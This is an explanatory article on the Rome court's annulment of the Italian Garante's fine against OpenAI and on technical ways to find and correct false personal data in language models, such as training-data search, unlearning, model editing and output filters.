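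The dispute was about how to read a 2019 EDPB opinion on companies that acquire an EU establishment while a case against them is open. The EDPB concluded that the case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already reached a final decision. The Garante read this as applying only to continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the question "mainly" concerned those. The judge rejected that reading because "mainly" does not mean "only". The Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings in January 2024 but did not decide until November, so it should have handed over the whole case when the DPC recognised the Irish subsidiary in February.

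The judge also objected to the Garante's reading on practical grounds. If jurisdiction depended on whether a breach was complete or continuing, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew whether the regulator could act. Different regulators might also end up handling parts of the same case, as had happened with OpenAI.

This is a sensible reason for a clear rule, but the rule lets a company move a well-advanced investigation to another country by opening an office there. As a safeguard, the office must be a genuine establishment, and noyb disputes that OpenAI's Irish office is one. The judge treated the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's only EU establishment and did not examine who makes decisions about the company's models. The judgment therefore leaves noyb's argument unresolved, although it makes that argument harder to win in practice.

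The judgment does not address whether ChatGPT's false statements break the law. The full grounds became available on 28 May 2026, and PPC Land cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga as saying that the court never examined OpenAI's compliance. An earlier commentary, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), argues that the Garante's findings were hard to contest on their merits. Those findings concerned the legal basis, transparency and age checks; the Garante had made no finding on accuracy.

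There is no known report of an appeal, but the Garante may still have filed one. Italy's Court of Cassation has reversed the Rome court in a similar situation. According to the legal blog GALA, it overturned the annulment of the Garante's fine of more than €26 million against the energy company Enel, in a dispute about a procedural deadline. But even a successful appeal over OpenAI's fine would not produce an Italian ruling on accuracy, because the Garante had left that charge to the DPC.

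### What the files are evidence of

The files are most useful as evidence of how OpenAI responds. According to their complaints, none of the three men who objected to a false statement got it corrected on request. OpenAI's description of its general practice was more favourable than its answers to the people who complained. Schrems made his request two weeks after OpenAI had told the Garante that it corrects errors where possible, but it told him that it could not block only the wrong date.

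People have little reason to go to a regulator if OpenAI corrects its errors about them, so most complaints will be about failures even if the company often succeeds. Each side also describes events in its own favour. OpenAI told the Garante that it had received no complaints or requests to exercise data rights between November 2022 and March 2023, but Olejnik says in his complaint that he made his request on 27 March 2023. OpenAI may have meant only requests from Italy.

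The files are poor evidence of what the law requires. OpenAI's offers to block a name show what it was willing to do, but no authority in these cases has decided whether blocking satisfies Article 16. The files also cannot show how often ChatGPT makes false statements about people. Holmen's case came to light because the answer was so shocking, and nobody counted the ordinary answers about other people. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose the people first and then check what the model generates about each one.

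## Technical tests: finding and correcting what a model says about a person

A developer that receives an access request can search for the person in its training text or in its model's answers. Each search misses things the other can find, and even together they do not give a full list of what the model might say about the person.

### Searching the training data

OpenAI told the Dutch complainant that it had no index for finding material about an individual in its training data, and it searched only for an email address. Such an index is possible, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The software sorts every passage in advance by its opening words, like the entries in a dictionary, so it can find a phrase without reading everything else. It then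 compares a model's answer with the index and shows the documents that share long or unusual strings of words with the answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on a single server with 40 terabytes of disk space.

The tool is meant to help users explore a model's answers, but looking up a name is a simpler use of the same index. Any developer that still has its training data could build such an index, so not having one is more a choice than a technical limit.

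A search for exact words still misses a page that misspells a name or refers to someone only as "the mayor". Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Karlstad University in Sweden, adds that a model may not memorise text it was trained on. A search of the training data also cannot find a hallucination, so it would probably have missed the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. It would still have been worth telling him that the search found nothing, because that would suggest that the story had no source to correct.

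### Prompting the model

Asking the model questions can reveal hallucinations as well as memorised text, but only if they appear during the test. If a falsehood appears in a share p of the answers to a prompt, the chance that n independent tries all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the falsehood appears in 2 percent of answers, a tester who asks 50 times has a 36 percent chance of missing it. The tester would need to ask 149 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, or 2,995 times if it appeared in one answer in a thousand. These numbers apply to a single prompt, so a clean result for "Who is this person?" does not rule out false answers to "Has this person ever been in court?"

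Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork if they can read a model's probabilities directly. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tested 15 models on 200 people with entries in the database Wikidata, half of them well known. Staufer inserted a true value and 100 false ones into sentences such as "Jane's profession is biologist", calculated the probability the model gave each version, and then adjusted for what the model would predict about an unnamed person or someone with a similar name. Staufer repeated this with eleven wordings for each of five facts, such as birthplace and occupation.

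The strict definition requires the true value to rank first in every wording. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8 percent of the facts about well-known people and 22.4 percent of those about lesser-known people. When ranking first in any one wording was enough, the figure for well-known people rose above 80 percent. The looser definition fits the EDPB's test better, since trying eleven wordings is not an unreasonable effort. But it can also count chance successes as memorisation. If the rankings were random, the true value would rank first in at least one wording in about a tenth of cases.

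Even the lesser-known people in that test were in Wikidata. For *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 ordinary adults from 19 EU countries. Participants entered their own names and chose which of 50 features to test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They judged 45 percent of the model's top answers correct. Accuracy was 94 percent for sex or gender, 83 percent for sexual orientation and 74 percent for eye colour, and was among the lowest for date of birth, height and weight.

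The model could have guessed many of these. Accuracy was 50 percent for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28 percent for those who thought it did not. Staufer and Morehouse argue that guessing cannot easily explain the results, because the model also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. However, their tool gave the model the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with 20 random pairs of letters, and "Bl" is a strong hint for an eye colour. The tool compared results with those for an unnamed person, which should remove some of this effect, but the accuracy figures are still a poor guide to what GPT-4o would say without the hint.

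In a later paper on the same study, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026), Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer does not show whether the model memorised it, inferred it from other clues or relied on what is common in the population. A full date of birth is an exception, since a random guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. A company could prompt its model and tell people what it says about them, but often could not tell them where the statement came from.

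The study also provides little evidence about the most sensitive data, because fewer than 3 percent of the tool's users tested their phone number or medical conditions. In a separate survey, people worried most about those two and their home address. Users considered only 4 percent of the answers a privacy violation, but 72 percent of users said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them.

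### Retraining and unlearning

To retrain a model, a developer removes or corrects the documents about a person and trains a new model from the beginning. According to Nolte and colleagues, the energy alone can cost several million dollars. The CNIL accepts that costs can justify a refusal.

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without fully retraining it. Exact unlearning guarantees the same result as if the model had never been trained on the data. In one design, the developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove someone's data, the developer retrains only the models that used that data. The developer must choose this design before training, and Nolte and colleagues point out that companies cannot add such methods to existing systems.

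Both remedies change the model itself, but removing a fact does not stop a model from inventing another. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares two small Llama models, one trained on all the made-up authors in a benchmark and one trained on only some of them. When asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain day in 1930, the first model correctly answered "Moshe Ben-David", and the second, which had never seen this author, answered "Amos Golan". A test of forgetting counts the second answer as a success because the original name is gone, but under the right to rectification a confident wrong name would be a new error.

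Approximate unlearning is cheaper because the developer starts from the existing model. It collects the statements to remove, trains the model further to make them less probable, and trains it on other examples to preserve its remaining abilities. Researchers usually check the result by having the model choose the most probable next token every time. Chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 random answers to each question and estimated how often at least one answer would reveal the fact:

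| Version of the model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO, an existing unlearning method | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE, the paper's new method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget, but this may be too strong. A model retrained without the facts still produced them at least once in 128 answers for 62 percent of questions, presumably by guessing, so much of NPO's 74.5 percent may also come from guessing.

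RULE repeatedly looks for answers that still reveal the fact and trains the model against them. Its score is far below the retrained model's, which suggests that the model has learned to avoid the right answer. This could suit someone who wants to suppress one known falsehood. But the result comes from one benchmark's questions and a model with only about a billion weights. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also warns that someone may still be able to get the information in another way, even if a model passes such a benchmark.

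Magnussen and Böhme (2026) point out in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that approximate unlearning changes the weights but does not supply the correct fact. A developer could add the correct fact through further training. Grasshoff and colleagues also note that someone who can query the model before and after unlearning may be able to reconstruct the deleted data by comparing its outputs.

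### Editing the weights

Model editing comes closest to rectification because it replaces one fact with another. The developer identifies the parts of the network that contribute most to the old answer and changes their weights until the model gives the new one.

Staufer and Morehouse write that such methods are improving but still struggle to work at scale, guarantee a result and withstand attempts to recover the old information. A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In Staufer's test, Llama 3.1 8B often ranked a true fact first in one wording but not in all eleven. A company that corrected someone's birth date by editing the model would therefore have to check the new date with many wordings, not only the one in the complaint.

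### Filtering the answer

An output filter is software that blocks or alters a model's answer without changing the model. It is quick to install, but a crude one can harm the person it is meant to protect. In August 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a child abuser and a con man, attributing to him crimes he had reported on. According to Magnussen and Böhme, the remedy was a filter that stopped Copilot from using his name at all, which could also prevent readers and possible employers from finding his work.

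A filter that blocks a name affects everyone who has that name. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had called a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. ChatGPT also could not write "David Mayer", which OpenAI blamed on a tool that had flagged the name by mistake. While the block lasted, no David Mayer could get ChatGPT to write a letter or summarise a document that included his name.

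A better filter would block a particular claim about a particular person. It would have to work out which Brian Hood an answer was about, and recognise the claim when it was worded differently. Another language model may not do this reliably, since *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that such models can fail even to recognise an ambiguous name as a name. Users have also found ways around filters, and Grasshoff and colleagues see little role for filters except as an emergency measure.

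### Searching the web

Web search lets a model draw on more than its weights. Once ChatGPT could search for Holmen, it could answer from real pages instead of inventing an answer. But adding search does not change the weights, so the murder story could return if ChatGPT, or another product using the same model, answered without searching.

Giving a model access to search does not guarantee accuracy either. Copilot was connected to Microsoft's Bing search engine when it accused Bernklau of crimes that were linked to his name through his own articles. Search also makes access requests harder to answer fully. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how models with web tools can combine scattered public traces of a person into a profile. A company could search its training data and test the model's weights and still miss a profile that its chatbot would put together on request.

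### Declining to answer

Developers could also train models to answer "I don't know". Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising false statements about people more heavily during training, or training models to decline questions about people who are not famous. Either approach changes the model and, unlike unlearning, does not require anyone to find the falsehood first. This would have protected Holmen, but it would help Max Schrems less if he wanted ChatGPT to give his real birthday.

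A model that declines to answer about unknown people can also be less accurate about well-known ones. When Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on invented names, Ministral 8B was the only one that showed almost no confidence in any answer. It also had the lowest accuracy on famous people.

### Copies of the model

Grasshoff and colleagues conclude from their survey that developers still lack the technical means to meet many of the GDPR's requirements. Even a perfect correction would change only the developer's own copy of the model. Other companies download models, train them further and pass them on, and each new version can retain what the original contained about a person. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

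A company that runs its model only as an online service can update the model in one place. If it gives the model to selected customers, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell them about a correction or erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL also wants the company to send them the updated model. Anyone who has adapted the old version would have to redo that work on the new one.

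For models that anyone can download, Article 17 requires the developer to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request, but Grasshoff and colleagues find no comparable duty for rectification. A person seeking a correction could send a request to every company that uses a version of the model, but would first have to find them. Companies in these supply chains often know only their own suppliers and customers.
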